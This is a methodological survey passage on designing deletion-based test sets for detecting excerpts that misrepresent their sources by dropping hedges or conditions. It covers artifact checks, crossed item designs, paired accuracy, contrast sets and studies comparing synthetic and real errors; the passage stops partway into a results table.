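A test set has thousands of different words, so some will seem to be associated with a label by chance. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test of commonsense knowledge, divides a 1% significance level among its 3,852 words, so a word's z-score must be beyond about ±4.7. It also excludes words that appear fewer than 20 times. By this standard, 83 words were associated with a label. Checks on a deletion-based test set should also cover pairs of words, since "did find" may reveal a deletion when neither word does alone.

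Some traces don't involve particular words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, looked for them in ten collections of human-written and machine-written scientific texts. They trained a simple classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, none of which recorded which words appeared. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. On three collections of abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, it scored 0.951 or more, while the best of three ordinary detectors reached 0.868.

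The reason was that the human abstracts had kept the line breaks and spacing of their source files, while the language models had returned clean blocks of text. In one collection, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting, the classifier's scores fell to about 0.73–0.75 on the three arXiv collections and hardly changed on the other seven.

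The same thing could easily happen in a deletion-based test set. If a language model edits the misleading excerpts while a program copies the faithful ones from a PDF, only the faithful ones will have the PDF's line breaks. If a program deletes "may", it can leave a double space in the misleading excerpt.

RoBERTa, a language model that represents extra spaces and line breaks, scored at least 0.995 on the arXiv collections. DeBERTa, which discards them before processing the text, scored 0.69–0.77, so checking a test set with DeBERTa alone would miss this kind of trace. But RoBERTa had learned little beyond these formatting differences. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the versions trained on arXiv abstracts on four collections without such differences, each version put every text in the same class. Standardising the training texts raised the average score on those four collections from 0.333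 to 0.652.

These tests show that a trace exists, but a particular detector may ignore it. To check whether detectors relied on formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the formatting of human ones without changing any words. On the arXiv collections, this reversed 42–58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of a control edit. Another detector's scores changed little on average. A similar experiment for deleted qualifiers would add a harmless trace to faithful excerpts, for example by changing "found" to "did find", and count how many the detector then flagged.

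A shuffled-label test shows whether an excerpt-only classifier's score could be luck. The experimenter randomly reassigns the labels, trains and tests the classifier again, and repeats this many times. If N shuffles produce k scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

(k + 1)/(N + 1).

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 30 shuffles for their high-scoring results, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.03. Kwon used 20,000 shuffles to compare two ways of recording doubt, which allowed a p-value as low as 0.00005. Kwon also shuffled the two versions within each claim, and labels in a test set of matched pairs should likewise be swapped only within pairs. A low p-value means that the classifier found a real pattern, but that pattern may still be a trace left by the deletions.

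Both members of a pair also need to be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a classifier could recognise an excerpt's partner from training and guess the opposite label. In their study of insufficient evidence, Qiu and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all versions of a claim in the same split.

That study also shows that a detector can depend completely on a trace. In one version of the training data, the evidence for every "not enough information" item was a fixed message saying that there was none. Three kinds of model, each trained five times, achieved a perfect F1 for this label when the test used the same message. When the test used related text that didn't settle the claim, all 15 scored zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that could already handle the related text, scored 0.79 on it before this training and 0.05 afterwards.

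Having people confirm the labels doesn't remove the traces either. Some of the items that Qiu and colleagues' annotators confirmed used text from elsewhere in the right document, and simple surface features could still almost separate these items from the other kinds.

These experiments used related tasks rather than test sets made by deleting qualifiers, and some of the traces, such as a fixed message, are much cruder than a missing "may". Anyone who publishes a deletion-based test set therefore needs to run the same tests on it.

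### Why hedge frequency is an unstable signal

Faithful writing varies in how much it hedges, so a detector that relies on missing hedges may be unreliable outside the test set, even though overconfident excerpts do contain fewer hedges.

Hedging varies by field. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to look for hedges in articles from eight journals. The model detected them in nearly all the articles in most of the journals, but less often in one on electronics and one on fractional calculus and fractals. Mathematical results often need no hedge, so a detector that labels every excerpt without a hedge as misleading would wrongly flag many of them.

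An excerpt's confidence can also depend on which part of the article it comes from. In six of the eight journals, the model rated the main claim weakest in the discussion section and usually stronger in the abstract. If a test set took its faithful excerpts from discussions and its misleading ones from abstracts, the two groups would differ in confidence before anyone edited them. The ratings come from one model and cover one publisher's journals, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

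Hedging also changes over time. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their abstracts, the combined rate of ten kinds of hedge, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8% after the release of ChatGPT, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. It fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so a different mix of conferences can't explain the whole change. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words.

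Jang and colleagues think language models are removing expressions of caution when researchers write with them, but limit this conclusion to machine learning. The trend may also be older than ChatGPT. Thelwall cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles from the journal *Science* that showed a decline between 1997 and 2021.

Hedges were rare in the machine-learning abstracts even before their use fell. The average abstract had 177 words, so there was about one listed hedge for every three abstracts before ChatGPT's release and one for every four afterwards. If a typical sentence has 25 words, fewer than 5% of sentences contained one. A detector that treated a missing hedge as a sign of deception would flag almost every faithful sentence from these abstracts. A test set built from sentences chosen because they contain hedges would not reveal this problem.

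Even a moderate drop in the use of hedges would lower the rule's score. In the earlier example, 60% of unedited excerpts and 10% of edited ones contained a hedge. If both shares fell by 22.8%, to 46% and 8%, the rule's balanced accuracy would fall from 75% to 69%, and it would wrongly flag 54% of the unedited excerpts instead of 40%.

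## Building items that cannot be solved without the source

A test-set maker can pair the same excerpt with two source passages, one that it misrepresents and one that it represents faithfully. Traces of deletion in the excerpt then don't help a solver tell which item is misleading.

| Passage | Excerpt | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may reduce falls | The drug reduces falls | The drug reduces falls | Misleading |
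| The drug reduces falls | The drug reduces falls | The drug reduces falls | Not misleading |

A detector that sees only the excerpt and the claim receives the same input for both items. Suppose it flags that input with probability q. It is right about the misleading item with probability q and about the faithful item with probability 1 − q, so its expected accuracy is

[q + (1 − q)]/2 = ½.

A detector that always gives the same answer to the same input gets exactly one item right in each pair, so it scores 50% on the whole test set, no matter how strong the traces are or what data it trained on.

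The proof assumes that one detector judges both items in a pair, so both must again be on the same side of any train-test split.

### Crossing two excerpts with two passages

The pair is flawed because a detector can now ignore the excerpt and score 100% by flagging every item whose passage contains "may". If the test-set maker produced the second passage by deleting "may" from the first, that passage could also contain a double space or a wrong verb form.

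Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case of this. They made three copies of every SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the photo caption with that label. A classifier that saw only the second sentence could do no better than chance, while one that saw both could get every item right by reading off the label.

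Test writers can make the source necessary by writing two passages that each qualify a different statement and pairing both with the same two excerpts. In a simplified version of the drug example, each claim repeats its excerpt.

| | Excerpt: "The drug reduces falls" | Excerpt: "The drug reduces fractures" |
|---|---|---|
| Passage: "The drug may reduce falls, and it reduces fractures" | Misleading | Not misleading |
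| Passage: "The drug reduces falls, and it may reduce fractures" | Not misleading | Misleading |

Each excerpt appears once with each label, and so does each passage. The proof therefore applies to detectors given only the passage and to detectors given only the excerpt and claim. The two passages contain exactly the same words in a different order. A detector given the passage and the claim can get all four items right, but this isn't a shortcut, because it has to determine whether the passage supports the claim.

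Crossing also limits detectors that add up weak hints from both texts. Suppose a detector gives each excerpt a score a and each passage a score b, and flags an item if a + b exceeds a threshold t. To get all four items right, the two misleading items must total more than 2t and the two faithful items no more than 2t. But the two totals are equal, because each includes both excerpts' scores and both passages' scores once. The detector can therefore get at most three of the four items right.

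Hints that work only when both texts are visible are harder to rule out. Feng and colleagues found one in SNLI, which pairs a caption with a second sentence. A classifier scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when it also saw the caption's last noun. Given the noun "camera", for example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people in the training captions smile at cameras. A score of 50% from each text alone is good evidence against simple traces, but it doesn't prove that a test set has no shortcuts.

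*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* used a crossed design for FEVER, where clues to the label in the claims themselves were a serious problem. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that, on claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", a classifier was right 79.1% of the time without the evidence and 92.2% with it.

For the new test, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* started with 239 claim-evidence pairs and added a handwritten second pair for each, with the same label but contrary facts. One original claim was that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and its evidence linked him to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. In the new claim he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and in the new evidence he was born in Havana and never left the country. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs reverses both labels, so each original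 pair yields four items, 956 in total.

Three models that had scored 81–86% on ordinary FEVER items scored only 56–59% on the new ones. Two people who checked 285 of the items agreed with 94% of the labels, so confusing items are unlikely to explain the drop. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists later results of 55–66%, some from models trained with the aim of making them rely less on clues in the claim. All these models are old, but the results show how far a good score can fall when models can no longer guess the answer from the claim alone.

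Writing the extra texts takes the most work, but Wikipedia's revision history might supply some of them. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), changes to Wikipedia articles over time motivated VitaminC, which pairs a claim with two similar texts, one supporting it and one contradicting it. A revision that adds or removes a "may" would provide two passages written by people. These would still need crossing, because editors may add hedges more often than they remove them.

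### Paired accuracy and contrast sets

*Paired accuracy* is the share of matched pairs in which a detector classifies both members correctly. If aᵢ₁ is 1 when the detector is right about the misleading member of pair i, and aᵢ₀ is 1 when it is right about the other member, then over N pairs

paired accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ₁ · aᵢ₀.

CondaQA's bundles apply the same rule to four versions of a passage, so a bundle counts as correct only if the answers for all four versions are right. With two equally likely answers per item, independent guessing gets a pair right 25% of the time and a crossed group of four right 6.25% of the time.

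If the members of a pair differ only in their passages, a detector without access to the passage flags each member with the same probability q. It gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%, and zero for a detector that always gives the same answer to the same input. Ordinary accuracy would be 50% for both that detector and a coin flip. The items must appear separately, because a detector that could use the fact that exactly one member is misleading would get both right half the time by guessing.

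A detector with 80% accuracy could have a paired accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 60% if every error falls in a different pair, and 80% if the detector gets both items wrong in every pair that contains an error.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of scoring to larger groups of items in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A *contrast set* is a test item and slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. A model passes only if it answers every item in the set correctly. The researchers made contrast sets for ten existing tests. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, a model scored 86.1% on the original items and 71.1% on the edited ones, and passed 59.0% of the sets. For four of the ten tests, the researchers also answered the items themselves. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower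 on the edited versions, a much smaller drop than the models had on most of the tests.

One program that works out sentence structure scored 95.7% on a standard test but passed only 17.3% of its contrast sets, which is worse than choosing between the two plausible structures by coin flip. In a phrase such as "demanded talks with", it seemed to attach "with" to the same earlier word whatever came next. A detector that gave an excerpt the same verdict whatever the source said would fail in the same way.

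Most of the edits took one to three minutes each, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a test's creators make the edits themselves, without looking at any model's answers, because items written in response to a model's answers will target that model's particular weaknesses. They also warn that a contrast set can only reveal failures, since a model that passes may still fail on a nearby edit that nobody wrote.

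### Adding harmless deletions

The crossed items about falls and fractures still have a shortcut. Both misleading excerpts have lost "may" and both faithful excerpts have lost nothing, so a cue-difference detector scores 100%. A test set needs to include harmless deletions to defeat this detector.

| Why the deletion is harmless | Passage | Excerpt | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word expresses the same limit | Side effects can sometimes occur | Side effects can occur | Side effects are possible |
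| The qualifier is irrelevant to the claim | The drug, which may cause nausea, reduces falls | The drug, which causes nausea, reduces falls | The drug reduces falls |
| The passage later asserts the unqualified statement | The drug may reduce falls. A later trial confirmed that it does. | The drug reduces falls | The drug reduces falls |
| The claim keeps the qualifier | The drug may reduce falls | The drug reduces falls | The drug may reduce falls |

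*Competency Problems* gives a theoretical reason to include many of these. If edits to the items in a biased dataset change the correct label half the time for each word, no single word in the edited items predicts the label. The proof assumes that the words, edits and label changes are all independent, which is unrealistic for language, so the researchers offer it only as a guideline.

In Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, the edits changed the answer 43% of the time for a typical word in the BoolQ questions, and afterwards almost no word had a detectable association with an answer. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and associations between words and labels were about as common as before. This small comparison suggests that in a deletion-based test set, deleting "may" or any other cue should be misleading in about half the items where that cue is deleted.

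Harmless deletions can introduce new traces. If every harmless item has a hedged claim, as in the last row of the table, a detector can sort the items from the claims alone. A safer method is to keep the excerpt, claim and deletion the same and change another part of the passage. The next example combines this method with crossing. Both passages begin "The drug may reduce falls and may reduce fractures."

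| Second sentence of the passage | Excerpt: "The drug reduces falls" | Excerpt: "The drug reduces fractures" |
|---|---|---|
| "A later trial confirmed the effect on falls but not the effect on fractures." | Not misleading | Misleading |
| "A later trial confirmed the effect on fractures but not the effect on falls." | Misleading | Not misleading |

Every excerpt here omits a "may" from its passage, so a cue-difference detector flags all four items and scores 50%. String matching does no better, because none of the excerpts appears word for word in its passage. To get all four right, a detector must connect the trial's result with the correct effect. But if every item used this wording, a detector could learn to look for the word after "confirmed the effect on", so the wording needs to vary.

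*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests inference about negation with items in which some negations do not affect the answer. Each of its 1,202 items has six versions, with up to two negations. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", for example, the negation has no effect on whether he fell. A program that ignores negation completely gets four of the six versions right, or about 67% overall, but scores zero on the two versions where exactly one negation matters. An early InstructGPT model's best result was 82% overall, but only 69% and 43% on those two versions.

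She and colleagues also describe a program that counts negations without checking what they apply to. It too would get four of the six versions right, but only one of its two failures would be the same. The overall score doesn't show this difference, so a test set's results need to be broken down by type of item.

A test set should include harmless deletions, to test whether a detector flags too many excerpts, and misleading deletions that remove no listed cue, to test whether it flags too few. If the passage reads "The jury is still out on the idea that the drug reduces falls", the excerpt "the drug reduces falls" is misleading, but few word lists would include "the jury is still out". A plain statement can also limit the population, as in "We gave the drug to 40 nursing-home residents. Falls became less common." An excerpt containing only the second sentence has lost no hedge, negation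 or condition, but it could be used to support a claim about the general public.

Faithful rewordings are also useful as test items. "Perhaps the drug reduces falls" is a fair version of "The drug may reduce falls", but a detector that looks for a missing "may" will flag it.

### Can a model judge whether a deletion was harmless?

Someone has to confirm that these deletions are harmless, and *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using a language model to do it. In the study, four models revised paragraphs from computer-science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The models often added qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported, such as a statement that the results "do not establish" some broader conclusion. Grok 4.7 then deleted only these qualifications, producing 144 pairs of full and trimmed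 paragraphs.

Two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored both versions from 1 to 10. On average, the trimmed versions scored 0.82 points lower overall and 1.12 points lower for soundness. Scores fell with both reviewers and for all four writers.

In 143 of the 144 trimmed paragraphs, every word came from the full version. An ungrounded qualification can still be useful, because the models that wrote the qualifications had seen only one paragraph. When two doctoral students checked 60 ungrounded qualifications from such rewrites against the full papers, both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Deleting a warranted qualification should lower a paragraph's score.

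Length is another possible explanation. Trimming removed about a fifth of the words. The overall score fell by 0.41 points in the third of pairs that lost the fewest words and by 1.24 in the third that lost the most. Liao and colleagues did not include a control that deleted equally long but unimportant phrases, and they did not ask people to score the trimmed versions. Four human readers found one model's heavily qualified rewrites harder to read than its lightly polished ones, but those versions also differed in other ways.

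Even so, the smallest deletions also lowered the scores, and most of the qualifications the students checked were redundant. A model's preference for the longer text is therefore poor evidence that a deletion was harmful. A test-set maker who relied on this preference could label many harmless deletions "misleading", which would make a cue-difference detector look better than it is.

The reviewers were rating the quality of a paragraph, and the bias could be smaller when the task is to judge whether a passage supports a claim. It could even be reversed, since the models that Peters and colleagues tested found some scientific statements more credible than people did. A sensible approach is to ask the model separately whether the excerpt and the passage each support the claim, without ever showing it the two texts together, so that it can't react to the missing words. People should check a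 sample of its answers, including some for items where the deleted phrase was equally long but unimportant.

### Other remedies and their costs

If a language model rewrites only the misleading excerpts, its style can reveal the label. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by using the same model to edit summaries for both labels in SummEdits, a test of whether summaries match their documents. An annotator first confirmed that a summary was accurate, and GPT-3.5-turbo then made many small edits to it. The same annotator labelled each result consistent, inconsistent or borderline. Discarding the borderline cases left 6,348 summaries, of which 37% were consistent. Agreement between annotators was about 0.9, and labelling took little work because each annotator had to read a document only once to judge many edits.

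Using one editor removes traces of the editor's style, but the edits themselves still differ between the labels. In the published examples, harmless edits replace words with synonyms, such as "new" for "novel", while harmful ones insert a "not" or an antonym.

Reusing items from an earlier test set can easily make a new one solvable without the source. *SummExecEdit* (2024) took its 2,121 inconsistent summaries from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, but reused 2,120 consistent summaries that GPT-3.5-turbo had edited for SummEdits. A detector could score well by recognising which model edited each summary.

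Another option is to discard the items that an excerpt-only baseline gets right. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied this for VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos. A language model that never saw the videos gained 17.9 points when it trained on part of the test set and answered the rest. One pattern it could learn was that over half of the counting questions had the answer "2".

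The researchers wrote filters that removed the most predictable 54% of the questions. A video model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the videos, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with them, down from 57.1. The gap therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filters also changed what the test measured, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

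Filtering could harm a deletion-based test set more. If a missing hedge reveals the label, filtering will remove most of the hedge deletions and leave a test of something else. Filtering also guarantees difficulty only for the baseline used to do it. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose makers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model, solved it easily. In a crossed test set, an excerpt-only baseline already can't get more than half the items right. Removing individual items would destroy the balance, so anyone who filters such a set should remove whole groups.

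**Holding out cues and editors.** If a detector trains on items from the same source as the test, the test-set maker can reserve some cues, or one editing model, for the test. For example, the training items might delete "may" and "might", and the test items "could" and "appears". *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes the equivalent for human writers, testing on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data. A large drop in score suggests that the detector had learned particular words or habits. A steady score is less informative, because different editors can leave the same traces, as Proebsting and Poliak found with GPT-4 and online workers. Holding out cues also leaves fewer training items, and rare cues may supply too few items for a reliable score.

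### Figures that a dataset paper should report

These remedies make different shortcuts harder, so a paper that introduces a deletion-based test set needs to report several scores.

| Figure | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy from the excerpt and claim, without the passage | Should be 50% in a crossed set. Anything else indicates an error in the construction or the data split |
| Accuracy from the passage alone | Should also be 50% in a crossed set |
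| Accuracy of a cue-difference detector and of string matching | Well above 50% means that the set needs more harmless deletions |
| Paired accuracy, for detectors and for people | Chance is 25%, and a detector that always gives the same answer to the same excerpt and claim scores 0% if only the passages differ |
| Accuracy by type of qualifier, separately for misleading and harmless deletions | Reveals a detector that succeeds only where it can ignore the qualifier or the claim |
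| Share of labels that people confirmed, with their agreement | Needed for harmless deletions as well as misleading ones |
| Number of items discarded at each step, by type | Shows whether filtering changed what the test measures |

It also helps to compare a detector with the best baseline item by item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* notes that the difference in accuracy equals gains (items only the detector gets right) minus losses (items only the baseline gets right). If the baseline scores 75% and the detector 80%, the detector may have gained 5% of the items and lost none, or gained 20% and lost 15%. In the second case, the detector works quite differently from the baseline, although its overall score is the same as in the first.

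A crossed set can also show whether a detector uses the passage at all. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses testing this by changing part of the input. A crossed set already contains the changed inputs, so a paper can report how often a detector's answer changes when only the passage changes.

Items that share a text are not independent, so researchers should calculate margins of error from the number of groups instead of the number of items. With 250 pairs, a paired accuracy of 60% has a margin of about six points either way, which is too wide to rank detectors that differ by two or three points.

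## Do results on manufactured excerpts carry over to real ones?

A test set with correct labels and no shortcuts can still poorly predict how a detector will perform on excerpts that people and language models produce in practice. Real errors may be of different types, be much rarer, or require different evidence to recognise. No study seems to have tested this for deleted qualifiers alone. The closest evidence comes from a tool that checks what AI systems store in memory and a detector trained on errors inserted into peer reviews.

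### Natural, induced and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov classify collections of hallucinations as natural, "semi-natural" (or induced) or synthetic, based on their *provenance*, meaning how the errors got there. The table applies their scheme to misleading excerpts.

| Provenance | How to collect misleading excerpts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Check the notes that a language model writes in ordinary use | Errors are rare, and their rate varies between models |
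| Induced | Make a model shorten passages drastically, then look for lost conditions | Errors caused by drastic shortening are too common |
| Synthetic | Delete "if taken daily" from a sentence | Errors reflect the choices of whoever wrote the deletion rules |

Under this scheme, KEEP-Bench contains induced errors. It had models compress texts to a small fraction of their length, so the models made the errors themselves, but under conditions the researchers had arranged.

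Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on the test set as well as the detector, so a good score on synthetic errors may not transfer to natural ones. They base this argument on how researchers build test sets. Their experiment examined how to score a detector that marks where an error is, and did not test whether scores transfer.

Natural errors also tend to come in groups. *OptArgus* (2026) tested software that checks language models' translations of practical problems into mathematical ones. Some of the natural translations had no mistakes and some had one, but many had several that overlapped. A real summary of the drug sentence could likewise lose both "may" and the age limit and add a wrong number. Deleting only one phrase per item keeps the labels clear but makes the items less like real errors.

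### Headlines that change what a speaker meant

Newspapers are a source of real misleading excerpts. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) studied quotations in Korean headlines and called a quotation "contextomized" if it changed the speaker's meaning. In one article, a financial expert said that "we may end up like Greece" if the country did not look after its finances. In the published translation, the headline quoted the expert as saying "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon".

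This headline omits both the condition and "may", but someone also reworded it, so deletion alone would not produce it. The Korean version begins with a word meaning roughly "at this rate", which keeps a trace of the condition. The English translation leaves that word out.

Song and colleagues sampled 2,000 articles and removed those whose headline quotation appeared word for word in the article. Of the remaining 1,600, 814 had contextomized quotations and 786 had harmless changes, such as a synonym or a missing unimportant phrase. Roughly two in five of the sampled headlines therefore changed the speaker's meaning, compared with three of the 1,383 word-for-word quotations that Worledge and colleagues checked. The harmless changes are also useful, because a test-set maker would otherwise have to invent them. However, the collection can't include exact quotations that mislead because of where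 they start or stop.

After two weeks of training, the two annotators, both journalism students, reached an agreement of 0.93 (Krippendorff's α) on 200 articles. The best detector had an F1 of 0.77. If that figure is for the contextomized class, the detector did only slightly better than a program that flagged every headline, which would score 0.67. The detector compared each headline with only the most similar quotation in the article, so it wrongly flagged some headlines that fairly combined two quotations.

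### Research reports that overstate their sources

Language models that search the web and write reports produce another kind of natural error. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim "smoothed" if some of the cited documents support it but it is stronger or broader than they justify as a whole. For each main claim in a report, a language model collects supporting evidence from the cited documents with one prompt and limiting or contradicting evidence with another. GPT-5 then scores the claim by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the documents.

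| Score | Repair | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing |
| 2 | Append | The claim needs a caveat, but its conclusion stays the same |
| 3 | Revise | The scope, quantity, comparison or confidence must change, but the general direction survives |
| 4 | Recast | The conclusion must become much narrower, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace | The evidence requires a different conclusion |

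Restoring a deleted "may" would usually count as a revision, because it changes how confidently the claim is stated. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the scale could help a test-set maker separate serious deletions from trivial ones.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The table shows the results for the largest set, with 404 to 445 claims per system.

| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
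|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.93 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.95 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% |

These rates are probably too high. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves, and one of them gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored 3 or more. Compared with this researcher, GPT-5 was more lenient towards Luna, a model from the same company, and harsher towards DR Tulu and Gemini. Still, judge models from Google and Anthropic ranked the three systems in the same order as GPT-5 did, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

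Only some of the smoothed claims resemble deletions. Singha Roy and colleagues describe three common patterns:

- In *scope expansion*, a claim drops the conditions under which a result held. Deleting a condition or a population limit imitates this well.
- In *premature closure*, a claim uses conclusive wording such as "definitively proves". The model has added words here, and a deletion can't do that.
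- In *unsupported composition*, a claim combines several findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report asserted that three ways of speeding up a model would work together, when the sources had only examined them separately.

The text a model worked from may also have lacked the qualifier. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. A detector that checks such a report against the same snippets would miss the qualifier too, so it needs the whole page.

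### FACTWASH: made-up phrasings and real records

FACTWASH, Kwon's tool for checking AI memory, comes closest to a direct test. In Kwon's example, an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system stores a statement, without the hedge, that Alice became an administrator on a certain date, and a later step gives Alice access she never had.

The tool mainly checks whether a stored sentence has lost a negation, condition, hedge, attribution or date that was in the source. It compares each stored sentence with the source sentence that shares the most content words. It also checks for missing inputs and totals that no longer add up.

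Kwon first measured how well the word lists find cues, using 105,596 sentences that other researchers had annotated. The scores come from documents Kwon had not used to improve the lists.

| Type of cue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 89% | 94% | 0.91 |
| Hedge | 89% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Condition | 61% | 67% | 0.64 |
| Attribution | 91% | 49% | 0.63 |

English has few explicit negation words, so the list was nearly complete after Kwon added three terms. No other candidate was accurate and common enough to include. The same procedure raised recall for hedges from 47% to 66% and for attributions from 42% to 49%, but both lists still miss many cases because people can express doubt or mention a source in so many ways. For conditions, the only improvement came from narrowing terms such as "subject to", which often doesn't express a condition.

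Another experiment shows how quickly a detector can overfit a test set. Kwon wrote some hedged and attributed phrases that the detector's word lists did not cover, then added forty terms to catch them. Recall on those phrases rose from 25% to 92%, but it was 14% on a second set of similar phrases that Kwon wrote afterwards. Three more rounds of additions from other collections raised this to 29%, or four phrases out of fourteen instead of two. A deletion-based test set has the same weakness if its maker and the detector's developer use similar word lists.

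Kwon also compared the tool with language models that read the source and the stored record and judged whether the record would mislead someone. The made-up records used phrases that Kwon chose to evade the word lists. The real records were written by a language model while a memory system was running normally.

| Records | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up (26 of 46 misleading) | FACTWASH | 100% | 58% |
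| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 92% |
| Real (20 of 44 misleading) | FACTWASH | 73% | 95% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 50% |

Haiku found far more of the misleading records than FACTWASH did in the made-up set, but far fewer in the real one. Its explanations suggest this was because it often passed real records that kept the "core fact" but dropped the doubt about it. It did better when the source contained an obvious marker such as "rumor has it".

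The comparison on the real records was not quite fair, because Kwon had set the tool's threshold for matching sentences on the same collection. Kwon also tried only one set of instructions for the judges, and others might work better. Still, the difference between finding 19 of the 20 misleading records and finding 6 is too large to be chance. A developer who had only the synthetic set would have chosen the wrong detector for the real records.

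### How often lost qualifiers are the problem

To find out how common the error is, Kwon had a language model write 1,415 memory records from emails of the energy company Enron, then labelled 101 of them without seeing the tool's verdicts. Of the 94 usable records, 29 would have misled a later reader, but only 2 of those had lost a qualifier. The other 27 contained false, invented or inferred claims. One record stated that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the email had only asked them whether logistics could build a report.

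In conversations full of hearsay, by contrast, 11 of 20 bad records had lost a qualifier. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but the percentages themselves, 7% and 55%, are rough. Kwon, the tool's author, was the only annotator, and on a second pass through 40 of the email records gave the same label to only 28. The hearsay conversations were constructed for an earlier study, and real conversations would presumably contain less hearsay, so Kwon treats 55% as an upper limit for that setting.

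A cue-difference detector had a precision of 34% on the email records, where the error is rare. About 16 of the 47 flagged records that Kwon labelled were bad. At most two of those 16 had lost a qualifier that mattered, because only two bad records in the whole sample had lost one. The rest were bad for reasons that the tool doesn't check. Most dropped qualifiers in these emails were harmless because nobody disputed the claims.

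Another test suggests that harmless deletions are common. If a memory system shortens "Alice can access the test server" to "Alice has server access", it overstates her access. Kwon considered catching such errors by flagging any record that kept a noun but dropped its modifier. This rule flagged 86 of 89 records that should have passed. A test set in which half the deletions are misleading is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not resemble the ordinary output of a system that shortens text.

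Real records can also lose a hedge and gain a new detail. Kwon gave mem0, a widely used memory program, the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". It stored as fact that Alice had been promoted, and added a date, "around late July or early August 2026".

### HalluPeer: 20 real errors and 252 false alarms

A larger study, *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training on manufactured errors helps a detector find real ones. The researchers had a language model insert errors into human-written reviews of machine-learning papers. The nine broad types of error include overgeneralization, exaggeration and changes of modality, such as replacing "might" with "will". The researchers then trained detectors to tell the edited reviews from the originals.

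The main detector, based on the model Qwen3-32B, was trained on reviews for the ICLR conference. It was then tested on edited and unedited reviews for another conference, NeurIPS, where it detected 85% of the reviews with inserted errors, and 87% of its flags were correct.

Two experts also read 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers and found 20 with errors, or 1.7%. The same detector found all 20. It also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. The published counts are per review, so its precision was

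20 / (20 + 252) = 7.4%.

The next table includes the other detectors that Lin and colleagues tried. They trained two on inserted errors and only gave instructions to the rest.

| Detector | Real errors found (of 20) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
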